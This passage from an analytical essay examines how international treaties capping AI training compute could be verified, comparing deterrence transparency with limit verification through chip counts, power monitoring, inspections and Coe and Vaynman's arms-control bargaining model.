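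The number 16 comes from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second with low-precision arithmetic, two and a half times the rate assumed earlier. Sixteen of them would then need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger hidden groups would be much faster:

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What an observer might see from outside |
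|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | A very large site with its own substations |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 4 months | A shipping container |
| 16 | 2 years | Nothing distinctive |

Satellites would be of limited use in enforcing this ban, because a cluster of 1,000 chips is probably too small for them to identify but could complete a forbidden run in less than two weeks. Enforcement would have to depend on sales records, chip tracking and informants. Scher and colleagues admit that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, though they set their limit below 100.

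The draft also restricts research, because better methods would undermine any fixed threshold. Historically, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²¹. This is below even the threshold for monitoring, and 16 H100s could train the model in three days. The draft bans work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or trainable with much less computation, but it allows research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

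Verifying the research ban would require monitoring people. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, and officials could interview them, track their job changes and offer asylum to whistleblowers. This might expose a large secret program, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

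Intelligence agencies would continue their own monitoring, and the parties would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites. A party that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the draft requires the executive council to approve each inspection by consensus, and the council's initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side would still not know what was at the site.

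The draft does not require data centers to be remote, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for deterrence. Scher and colleagues argue that if a state broke the agreement, others could probably shut down its data centers without much harm to people nearby, and that many data centers are already near cities. They suggest that sites be no more than 12 hours' travel from an international airport, so that inspectors can reach them easily. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small groups of chips might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely.

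The draft agreement still allows force. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a party with credible evidence that a facility was being used to develop superintelligence could sabotage or bomb it. Unlike MAIM, the draft would require the attacker to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the council would review the attack. Allowing force directly answers Hendrycks and colleagues' complaint that states break treaties when no threat of force backs them, but a mistaken judgment about compliance could then lead to war.

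Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to accept such a treaty. Part of the draft may also be out of date. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If they could, inspectors would have to monitor what people used them for, which would be more intrusive. Coding agents already do enough work for AI developers that a treaty written now might have to include such monitoring from the start.

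### How much certainty is enough

No combination of these methods would make cheating impossible. Arms-control officials therefore speak of adequate verification, which can detect significant cheating in time to respond. Whether verification is adequate depends partly on the instruments and partly on how much risk a government will accept.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) illustrates this with the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviets had reason to limit these visits, because inspectors might also spy.

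Neither number came from seismology. As an invented example, suppose that 50 unexplained tremors occurred in a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have had a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven a 55% chance. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious places first. Seven inspections were better than three, but no calculation could show that 55% was enough, because that depended on how much a state could gain from a few secret tests and how much it would lose if caught.

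The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never resolved their differences. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

Opponents of a nuclear test ban could always point to some remaining way to cheat, such as muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, notes that this was a real possibility but depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and what else an observer might notice. Opponents emphasized the assumptions most favorable to a cheater, while supporters emphasized how hard the trick would be to carry out. Governments debating an AI treaty could easily have the same argument about hidden computing clusters.

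As in 1963, governments could choose a limit they were able to verify. Two of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft. At the speed assumed in that draft, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, which would give other governments much longer to find it. But the higher limit would also allow far more powerful models. And if training methods kept improving threefold each year, three years later the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in about six weeks.

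As with deterrence, a prohibited training run has to be discovered before it ends, so Daley wants a treaty to include checks during training and a quick way to demand an explanation.

### Whether AI can be counted and capped

Some critics think that the whole approach is mistaken. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue that AI is a general-purpose capability and that it is a "category error" to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to it. A model might write a legal brief in the morning, help with a phishing campaign at noon and design proteins in the evening, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They add that chip-hours, models and engineering talent are not open to inspections or ceilings, and that China would cheat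 while American courts held the United States to its promises. (They say that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing the argument about counting.)

The example of the versatile model is a strong objection to a treaty that would allow peaceful uses of AI and ban military ones. It is a weaker objection to a cap on training, which would apply before anyone used the model. Inspectors can count chips today, and chip-hours are measurable, although the available methods may not be accurate enough. Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls on chips, which also require officials to find out where chips go. They describe how traders allegedly lied about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Such smuggling would weaken a treaty as well as export controls, but the United States can tighten its export controls without China's consent. A treaty would need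 China's cooperation even if inspectors could count chips more accurately.

The main argument for limiting compute is that the alternatives are worse. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Baker and colleagues considered tracking electricity or algorithms, but electricity has too many other uses and an algorithm can fit on a small storage device. Large groups of AI chips are more distinctive, and a training run leaves evidence before the model is ready.

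Daley considers compute a defensible measure for the near term but not a permanent one. Some models now gain abilities by calculating more when they answer a question, so a developer could improve a system without another large training run. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on compute could hold indefinitely, since chips are becoming faster and more numerous while training methods improve. They suggest using verification to monitor the most advanced systems, so governments can prepare defenses before the same abilities become cheap enough to spread.

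## What the same declaration tells a deterrer and a treaty verifier

A hypothetical case can show how far one declaration would serve both deterrence and a treaty. A state owns a million AI chips, each as fast as an H100. Each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of its rated speed. The state declares 900,000 chips, at 12 sites with 75,000 each, but not the other 100,000. A rival's military planners want to be able to detect and disable a bid for superintelligence, which they believe would take 500,000 chips and 90 days, or about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The rival's treaty inspectors want to confirm that no training run exceeds an agreed cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. All these figures are illustrative, and the planners' estimate is the most doubtful because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous project would need.

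### What a 90% declaration is worth

The declaration is useful to the planners because the dangerous project would take 450 days instead of 90 on the 100,000 hidden chips alone. To finish on time, the state would also have to use at least 400,000 declared chips. Those chips would occupy at least six of the 12 sites, and the planners know where all 12 are.

The omission matters more if the planners have to attack. If they believed the declaration, they would calculate that disabling six sites left the state with 450,000 chips, too few for the project. In fact the state would have 550,000, and could resume the project from a saved copy of the model if it could link them. Disabling a seventh site would reduce that to 475,000. Planners who suspect an omission of roughly this size can therefore allow for it by adding one site to their list, without finding the hidden chips.

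For the inspectors, the same omission makes the declaration nearly useless as proof of compliance. The hidden chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. Even 10,000 hidden chips could do it in 289 days. To be sure that no secret run could reach the cap within a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 7,900 chips, or 99.2% of the million.

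Subtracting the declared chips from an independent estimate of the total would not give verifiers a reliable count of undeclared chips. Suppose they estimate from factory and sales records that there are a million chips, give or take 5%, and 900,000 are declared. The number of undeclared chips could then be anywhere from 50,000 to 150,000, which is 100,000 give or take 50%.

The inspectors also have to worry about the declared chips. Together, these could reach the cap in a little over three days. A forbidden run would take up less than 1% of the chips' time in a year, and a chip count would not reveal it.

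### When the project needs fewer chips

The planners' comfort depends on the project needing 500,000 chips, a number that will fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, the same project will need only about 56,000 chips after two years. Any one of the declared sites would then be big enough. The 100,000 hidden chips would also be enough, and could finish the project in 50 days. The rival could disable all 12 declared sites and still fail to stop the project, so the planners would then have to find the hidden chips too.

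Scher and Thiergart use the common assumption of tripling, but current estimates vary widely. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four of them into an average gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight in that average goes to the cost of running models rather than training them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly gain in running them at about threefold. Estimates for training tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central figure of sixfold, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50.

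A secret project might improve even faster than this if it were catching up with models that others had already built, since it could copy their methods. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation that any developer has needed to match an existing level of ability. As the title suggests, it finds that this has fallen about 60-fold a year. In the invented case, these rates would have very different consequences:

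| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Chips the project needs after two years | When 100,000 hidden chips become enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 222,000 | 4 years |
| 2.5 times | 80,000 | 21 months |
| 3 times | 56,000 | 18 months |
| 10 times | 5,000 | 8 months |
| 60 times | 140 | 5 months |

The last row is hard to take literally because nobody has built the dangerous project yet, so a secret one would have nothing to copy. Some improvements also work much better in large training runs than in small ones, so a small hidden project might gain less from them. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about six times less computation than an older design in tiny runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. But Epoch AI also suspects that much of the recent improvement came from better training data, which a hidden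 project could easily copy and counting chips would not detect.

So the declaration might stop being good enough for deterrence after five months or after four years, and the planners would have trouble telling when, because much of the progress would take place inside the rival's laboratories. The inspectors' job would also get harder. With efficiency tripling, the cap would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, and 10,000 hidden chips could reach that in 32 days.

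### Two standards for the same evidence

The two purposes also differ in what their users do with the evidence:

| | Deterrence transparency | Limit verification |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Enough to rule out a hidden project of dangerous size. Here 90% is enough at first, but not after 18 months if efficiency triples yearly. | Enough to rule out a hidden run above the cap. Here 99.2% is enough to rule one out for a year. |
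| Precision | A rough count at each site | Chip counts and records of use accurate to within about 1% |
| Timing | Early enough to decide and attack before the project is finished | Preferably before a forbidden run ends, though later proof still establishes a breach |
| Knowledge of weak points | Essential, especially of power, cooling and security | Unnecessary for judging compliance |
| Who sees the evidence | The rival's leaders and intelligence services | Inspectors, the accused state and the other parties |
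| Cost of a false alarm | Sabotage of a harmless project, and perhaps a war | An unneeded inspection or pause, and some loss of trust |
| Cost of a miss | A rival that gains dominance or loses control of its AI | An unlawful model, and other states that may stop complying |

Missing a secret project could be equally bad for a deterrer and a treaty verifier if the parties set the treaty's cap just below the level they considered dangerous. The harm from a false alarm differs more reliably. Suppose a satellite picture suggests a 10% chance that a new building holds a secret project. Treaty inspectors can ask to visit, and if they find a cold-storage warehouse, they have wasted a day. Deterrence planners who had to decide at once, using the 5% threshold from the earlier example, would attack the building.

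### Four hard cases

**A compliant site underground.** Suppose that one of the 12 declared sites is deep underground and is used only to answer questions from chatbot customers. Inspectors can count the chips and check their use as they would anywhere else, and they find that the site complies. The planners, however, may be unable to bomb it. This hardly matters at first, because 75,000 chips are far too few for the dangerous project. Two years later, with efficiency tripling, the state could leave the treaty and complete the project there in about 67 days. The planners would have to rely on cyberattacks or on cutting off the power.

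The owner might have a defensive reason for building underground. Baker and colleagues mention shielding as one answer to the danger that a rival will use declared locations as military targets, but Hendrycks and colleagues want an understanding against this kind of protection. A government that wanted both a treaty and deterrence would have to negotiate a separate rule on hardening, because a compute cap doesn't limit how heavily a site is protected.

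An undeclared underground site would worry both inspectors and planners. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider underground or disguised sites on land a more likely way to evade a treaty than seabed sites.

**A visible site that exceeds the cap.** Another declared site trains a single model in plain view for 45 days and reaches 1.17 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 17% over the limit. The inspectors have to report a violation even if the model is harmless. The planners have no reason to act, because the run is less than a tenth the size of the one they fear and they could disable the site at any time.

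Their government might be tempted to ignore the violation, particularly if it wanted the other state's help on something else. But if it did, developers in both countries would conclude that the real limit was the point at which the other side was prepared to attack, rather than the number in the treaty.

Training may not stay in large data centers, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns. Developers can split a run across many small sites, each training a copy of the model on a small group of chips and exchanging results only occasionally. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, worked out how well inspectors could find such groups in the United States from their electricity use.

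A group of 16 H100s, with its cooling, draws about 26 kilowatts. That is as much as 20 American households, and the group draws it day and night, while most businesses use far less when they are closed. On a meter of its own, it would be easy to spot. Behind the meter of a much larger business it could escape notice, and Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to conceal one. Inspectors would have to visit a sample of them. If k of N possible sites hold hidden chips and inspectors visit n at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

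1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ.

At the speed assumed in the invented case, 250 groups of 16 chips would take two years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. (Parshall assumes a faster form of arithmetic and gets about 130 groups.) About 2,800 visits over the two years would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one group. For comparison, American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. The state could finish in about a month by using all 100,000 hidden chips, but these would occupy 6,250 sites, and about 110 random visits would give inspectors the same 95% chance. A lower cap would be much harder to check. For 10²⁵ FLOP, Parshall's state needs only 13 groups, and the inspectors need about 24,000 visits a year.

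Finding one site is enough for the inspectors, because it proves that the state has undeclared chips. It is of little use to the planners, who would have to find and disable most of 6,250 sites, many of them in ordinary commercial districts. The planners can ignore the problem in the first year, because a project that needs 500,000 chips would fill more than 31,000 such sites, and the chips at each site would have to hold a complete copy of the model in memory. When 56,000 chips are enough, the state would need 3,500 sites, and the planners would have no good way to threaten them.

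The utility BC Hydro dealt with a similar problem in British Columbia, where by the early 2010s cannabis growers were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites that each drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, by Parshall's estimate. BC Hydro compared the power it sent down its lines with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%. But it was looking for its own losses with its own meters, while foreign inspectors would depend on data from the government they were checking. Parshall's figures assume that those data are trustworthy and that every visit to the right building succeeds, and they leave out sites that generate their own power.

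**A site with military and consumer work.** At a fourth site, 60,000 chips serve consumers and 15,000 do secret military work. The military work may be legal under a cap on training, but inspectors can't exempt those 15,000 chips because they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 193 days. Inspectors need to establish that the chips are not training a large model, preferably without learning what the military work is.

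Power meters might be enough for this, because chips exchange results after every training step, which gives the power draw a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method of detecting training from this rhythm and tested it on simulated data centers, each used mainly for training or mainly for running finished models. Training would probably be harder to detect if only a minority of the chips did it while the rest ran a consumer service. A separate meter for the military hall would help.

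The planners would have to consider the site's civilian users, because an attack meant for 15,000 military chips could also cut off hospitals and banks that relied on the other 60,000. The state might have put military work there to discourage an attack, or because the site had spare room. Moving the military chips to a separate building would make inspections simpler and an attack less harmful to civilians, but it would also show the rival which building to attack.

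### From the first declaration to a cap

The original declaration would still give treaty inspectors 12 places to start. Before they could use it to verify a cap, they would need a national total that both sides accepted. They would add up the chips that factories had delivered to the country and any known to have been smuggled in, subtract exports and documented disposals, and compare the result with the chips at the declared sites. In the hypothetical case, the declared chips would fall 100,000 short, and the state would have to present the missing chips or show what had happened to them.

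Inspectors would also need to check what the chips were doing and to consider small gaps together. In a year, 4,000 hidden chips and half a percent of the declared chips' time could together reach 10²⁶ FLOP, though neither could alone. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer, for example by allowing each kind of gap only half of what the overall limit would permit.

A chip count starts to go out of date as soon as chips leave a site. If inspectors visited the 12 sites one after another, the state could show them the same chips twice, so they would need continuous custody of every chip. The MIRI draft treaty's requirement to update the chip register at least every 90 days would not be enough on its own, since 100,000 chips could complete three forbidden runs between updates.

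A treaty accusation needs evidence that the accused state and the other parties can examine. A deterrer's planners can act on a spy's report without explaining themselves, and they may prefer to keep quiet about a hidden site, because the owner would move the chips if it learned that they knew. A spy's report could still help a treaty verifier if it led to an inspection whose results everyone could see.

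Finally, the parties would need to agree on how to handle disputes. Baker and colleagues list possible steps, including requesting clarification, conducting a focused investigation, monitoring more closely, temporarily pausing the chips in question and imposing partial penalties. The pause would have to be available early, because a six-week dispute would outlast a 29-day run. The parties would also have to decide who was to blame if a company broke the cap. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory, so that failure to report could be a sign of complicity.

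All this work would start from a declaration that the state had made under threat of attack, when it had good reason to under-report. Declaring a site would make it easier to attack, and hidden chips would let the state start again afterward. The state would gain little by omitting a campus that satellites had already photographed, so the missing chips would mostly be at small, scattered or disguised sites. Those sites are the hardest for inspectors to find, and they matter much more to a cap than to deterrence in its first year.

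Parshall gives a rule for when evasion pays, which also applies to a false declaration. A rational state will cheat if its chance of being caught is lower than

gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

If the state values its hidden reserve as much as it fears the penalty, a 50% chance of discovery is enough to keep it honest. If the danger of attack makes the reserve worth four times the penalty, inspectors need an 80% chance of finding it. Threatening to punish false declarations by force would let the rival raise the penalty, but it would also make a hidden reserve more valuable.

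Under-reporting would spoil the baseline if negotiators accepted 900,000 as the national total. It would do much less harm if they used the declaration only as a list of places to visit and worked out the total from factory, sales and electricity records. Correcting the number could still be dangerous, because a state that admitted to another 100,000 chips would be confessing to a false declaration, and its rival might mistake the reserve for a secret bid for dominance. The treaty could allow one revised declaration without penalty before the cap took effect. Even then, the state might admit to 60,000 chips and keep 40,000 hidden, which could reach the cap in 72 days. Inspectors could catch this only if their own estimate of the total was accurate enough to reveal the missing 40,000.

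## Why monitoring that reassures one side can endanger the other

A state might hide chips from inspectors even if it intended to comply with a cap, because the evidence that satisfied the inspectors could also help someone plan an attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main reason governments so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

Rivals could often keep the same balance of power for much less money if they all armed less. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the others would secretly cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a government could let foreign inspectors go anywhere at any time, and then nobody would have to take its word for anything. But inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how the base is guarded and what other weapons it holds. Coe and Vaynman call this problem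 the transparency–security trade-off.

The great powers faced this problem between the world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyard. Limits on aircraft and armies were harder to verify without inspections, since a country could turn airliners into bombers and civilians into soldiers. Allied inspectors had already monitored such limits in defeated Germany, so governments knew inspections were possible. But Britain refused to let inspectors in. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it had promised to defend France against a German attack. If French inspectors had seen what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would have had reason to doubt the promise.

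Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the inspections of Iraq and in the Cold War. SALT I relied on satellites, and the INF Treaty allowed inspections only after negotiators had restricted what inspectors could see. The arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes the cases important but doesn't establish how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

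### The model

The model has two states, A, which monitors, and B, which might arm. In each period they divide something worth 1, such as influence over a region. A either offers B a share or takes a costly action against it, which could be an invasion, a limited strike, a covert operation, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring and whether to accept. If B accepts, it can then try to arm in secret. Everyone can tell if an attempt succeeds, but a failed attempt may go unnoticed, and B can try again.

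In a deal, B promises not to arm and A rewards B with better offers. Under a closed deal, A relies on its own satellites and spies. Under an open deal, B also admits inspectors, permits overflights or hands over information, which raises A's chance of detecting an attempt to arm. The symbols below are lightly adapted from the paper, and the example values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
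|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth now | 0.9 |
| 1/(1 − δ) | The total that A and B can divide over all periods if they keep the peace | 10 |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt to arm | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.3 |
| τ | Chance that A detects a failed attempt | To be worked out |
| Wᴮ(armed) | B's value once it has armed | 9 |
| Wᴬ(open), Wᴮ(open) | What A and B would get from a conflict that began while B was open | 4 plus or minus a shift |
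| Vᴬ(closed), Vᴮ(closed) | What A and B would get without a deal | 4 each |
| Pᴬ, Pᴮ | What A and B would get after A caught B cheating | The same as Wᴬ(open) and Wᴮ(open) |
| S | What the deal saves, 1/(1 − δ) − Pᴬ − Pᴮ | 2 |

If A would rather attack an open B than return to no deal, as in the example, Pᴬ and Pᴮ equal the conflict values. Otherwise, they equal the no-deal values.

An open deal has to satisfy two inequalities. The transparency requirement ensures that B does not cheat in secret:

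δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[Wᴮ(armed) − Pᴮ].

The left side is what B can expect to lose from one secret attempt, and the right side is what it can expect to gain after paying for the attempt. A can reward compliance with at most S, and B forfeits the reward if its attempt succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails and A detects it. A closed deal must meet only this requirement, with the detection probability that A can achieve from outside and the no-deal values in place of Pᴬ and Pᴮ.

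The security requirement ensures that neither side prefers to break the deal openly:

1 + δWᴬ(open) − k + δ[λWᴮ(armed) + (1 − λ)Vᴮ(closed)] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

A could exploit what it had learned and attack while B was still open. B could expel the inspectors and try to arm. The deal must give each side at least as much as it would get this way, and the two amounts must fit within the total available. (The 1 at the start is the value of the current period, which they have already divided.)

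### A worked example

Suppose A can detect nothing from outside, and a conflict with a closed B would leave each side with 4 and destroy the remaining 2. Without a deal, the two sides would fight. B could expect about 6.3 from repeated attempts to arm, even if A conceded nothing in the meantime, and A could get 4 by fighting. These add up to about 10.3, but only 9.7 would be left after the cost of B's attempts, so no peaceful division would satisfy both.

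If inspectors learn little of military use, monitoring at level τ might shift 0.5τ of the conflict value from B to A. The transparency requirement then becomes

0.54 + 1.26τ ≥ 1.25 + 0.135τ,

which holds when τ is at least about 0.63. The security requirement becomes

9.45 + 0.45τ ≤ 10,

which holds even with perfect detection. A deal therefore works at any detection probability from about 63% upward.

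If inspectors learn a lot about B's weak points, monitoring might shift 1.5τ instead. The inequalities become

0.54 + 1.26τ ≥ 1.25 + 0.405τ and 9.45 + 1.35τ ≤ 10.

To keep B honest, A now needs a detection probability of at least 0.83, but the deal is safe only up to about 0.41, so no level of monitoring meets both requirements. At 0.83, A could get about 5.2 by attacking, and B could get about 5.4 by expelling the inspectors and arming. Together these exceed the 10 they have to divide. With these values, a deal is possible only if the shift is no more than about 0.88τ.

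B's desire to arm is not enough to prevent a deal. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring gave A no military advantage, some level of imperfect monitoring would always make a deal possible. Their proof assumes periods short enough that B has little chance of arming before A can react.

### When exposure to attack is the purpose

Coe and Vaynman do not discuss AI, so applying their model to MAIM goes beyond their paper. A could be a government that fears a rival's AI project, and B could be the rival. The model fits MAIM in one important way, because A's action can be a limited strike or a covert operation, and Coe and Vaynman mention that inspectors might gather targeting intelligence for such strikes.

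In the example, the deal fails if B's openness adds more than 0.61 to what A would get from a conflict. Limit verification should keep that advantage as small as possible, but deterrence transparency is meant to preserve it, since A must know enough about B's data centers to disable them. Information that makes A's threat of sabotage more convincing also gives A more reason to attack B, even if B is complying.

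Some exposure is harmless to a treaty, because in the model, only the advantage that monitoring adds matters. If satellites have already photographed a campus, A can target it whether or not B signs the treaty, so B gives away little by declaring the campus's address. B has more to lose from inspections that show what satellites can't. For example, Baker and colleagues suggest copying a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a facility's design and visit during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. In a data center, such visits could show an attacker where the power and cooling lines run.

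Hardening could therefore make a treaty easier to reach. If B protected its data centers well enough to reduce the shift from 1.5τ to 0.5τ, it could safely admit the inspectors that A needed. Under MAIM, however, the two governments would have an understanding not to harden their data centers, which would keep the shift large.

In the example, B's greater vulnerability gives it more reason to cheat, even though A could punish it more severely. The detection A needs rises from 63% to 83%. Because A could do better by attacking, it demands more in return for keeping the peace. B then gets less from complying, so successful cheating becomes more attractive. This result depends on A gaining whatever B loses. Coe and Vaynman assume that openness can make a conflict less destructive overall, but not more. If sabotage hurt B far more than it helped A, the threat would do more to keep B honest.

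#### Whether mutual exposure cancels out

Even if both sides expose their projects, as a defender of MAIM could propose, the danger does not cancel out, because each side's temptation to attack adds to the other's. Coe and Vaynman extend their model in an online appendix to two states that can both arm and both be monitored. Each state must get at least as much from the deal as it would by closing its own sites and attacking while the other's were still open. If each could get about 5.2 this way, as A could in the example, a deal would have to provide 10.4, but there is only 10 to divide. If the trade-off is too severe for either side, there is no deal.

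The extension may exaggerate the problem for data centers, because it assumes that a state regains its protection when it expels inspectors. Its rival would still know where the buildings are and how they are laid out. The rival's missiles and hackers are also unlikely to be in the data center that the attacker destroys, so the rival could strike back. If the attacker expected retaliation to wipe out most of its gains, each state might get only 4.2 from attacking first, and the temptation to attack would no longer prevent a deal.

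The dangers of mutual exposure can cancel out, but only if both sides can still retaliate after being attacked and both know it. Missile submarines met this condition in the Cold War. It would be harder to meet if one side knew much more about the other's projects, or if the AI system under attack also ran the victim's cyber forces.

#### Whether sabotage is too limited to matter

Another reply is that disabling one AI project is much less serious than a war. B would then have less to fear from exposure, but A would also lose less by resorting to sabotage, and both sides would have less reason to preserve the deal. Suppose a conflict left each side with 4.5 instead of 4. The deal would then save only 1, and in the example even certain detection would not stop B from cheating, whether or not inspectors learned anything militarily useful.

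That result depends heavily on how fast B can arm. If an attempt had a 5% chance of success instead of 30%, a detection probability of about 12% would be enough, again assuming that inspectors learned nothing militarily useful. A sudden breakthrough in AI is therefore a problem for a treaty as well as for deterrence.

The most promising way to combine deterrence with a treaty might be a threat that works only against a forbidden project. For example, suppose A could corrupt large training runs but do nothing else to B's data centers. A would gain nothing by using this ability against a site that only served chatbot customers, so B could comply without fearing it. Bombing a site or cutting off its power would not be selective in this way, because either would also stop lawful work. The model does not capture selective threats, because in it A's gain from attacking is the same whether or not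 B has just tried to arm.

### Where AI data centers fall on two scales

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. As Daley explains, Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe compare technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how tightly each is integrated into the rest of a country's armed forces and economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and a close look reveals more secrets when the technology is tightly integrated with other work.

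Missiles in silos are easy to limit because nothing in civilian life looks like them and they sit apart from other forces. A plant that enriches uranium can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's tanks and aircraft. Satellites are hard to limit, both because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and because armies and businesses depend on satellites for so many things that inspections could reveal a great deal.

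AI in general resembles the satellites. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper arguing against a race to superintelligence, accepts that this makes arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed. But it argues that a project to build superintelligence would be different, because it would need the largest data centers, which would distinguish it from most civilian AI, and because the economy could not yet depend on a system that did not exist. States could protect most of their secrets by keeping the chips that train such a system away from those that run military AI.

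The argument about size has weakened since early 2025. Companies now plan enormous campuses for ordinary commercial reasons, as Amazon is doing in Texas, so a very large data center is no longer a sign of an unusual project. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that spreading training over more sites or making it more efficient would weaken the argument further.

Different kinds of AI sites also fall at different points on the two scales:

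| Site | Distinguishing forbidden work from permitted work | What else inspectors might learn |
|---|---|---|
| A remote campus used only for training | The site is easy to find, but checking the size of a run requires access or records | Mainly the developer's methods |
| A cloud data center with commercial and military customers | Hard, because the same chips can do both kinds of work | Customers' secrets and the computing power available to the military |
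| A few hundred chips in an ordinary building | Very hard, because inspectors first have to find them | The business of every owner whose building they search |

Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments keep AI data centers out of military installations and separate from other computing, and they rate both measures as highly feasible within one or two years. Separation would let inspectors measure a whole building's power use without other machines confusing the result, but it would also show a rival where to strike.

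*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is more optimistic about detection. Even under pessimistic assumptions, it finds that many agreements could be verified without speculative technology, and that rules on AI in data centers could be verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One scheme would require governments to build and install special verification hardware, which states would still have to accept inside their most valuable data centers.

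States might not need perfect detection. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence is so dangerous to everyone that a state would race only if it expected others to race. Suppose a state valued mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a race between both states at 1 and holding back alone at 0. It would do better to hold back if it thought its rival was more than 11% likely to do the same. Coe and Vaynman's B is a harder case, because it wants to arm even if A does not. A real government could resemble either, depending on whether it expected superintelligence to bring dominance or disaster.

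### Why better sensors can also mean better spying

More precise monitoring technology could help by detecting more cheating with less intrusion. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that whether it does depends on three things: whether a state can use the technology without the other side's cooperation, whether the state can show the other side exactly what information it is collecting, and whether the technology makes concealment easier.

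Small satellites do well by these standards. They photograph sites without anyone's permission, with or without a treaty, so using the pictures to verify a limit creates no new danger. Many of the pictures are on sale, so a government can show them to its allies as proof of a violation without revealing what its own spy satellites can do. Once everyone can see where a base is, its owner loses less by letting inspectors visit. But satellites can miss small or well-hidden data centers.

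Instruments that work inside the other state's territory are more troublesome. The host can decide where a human inspector goes and how long the visit lasts, but can't control what the inspector notices or remembers. A fixed camera is easier to accept because both sides can check where it points and how much detail it records. A drone can easily leave its agreed route, and its owner may be unwilling to prove that it hasn't, because the proof would reveal how the drone works.

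Vaynman thinks AI will probably make agreements less likely overall. AI can search satellite images far faster than human analysts, which helps a state that monitors from outside. But a state that admits inspectors can't be sure what its rival's AI will infer from the information they bring home. The rival could reassure it only by revealing how the AI works, which even the AI's developers may not fully understand. AI can also help a state cheat by producing false satellite images or designing decoys that fool other AI systems.

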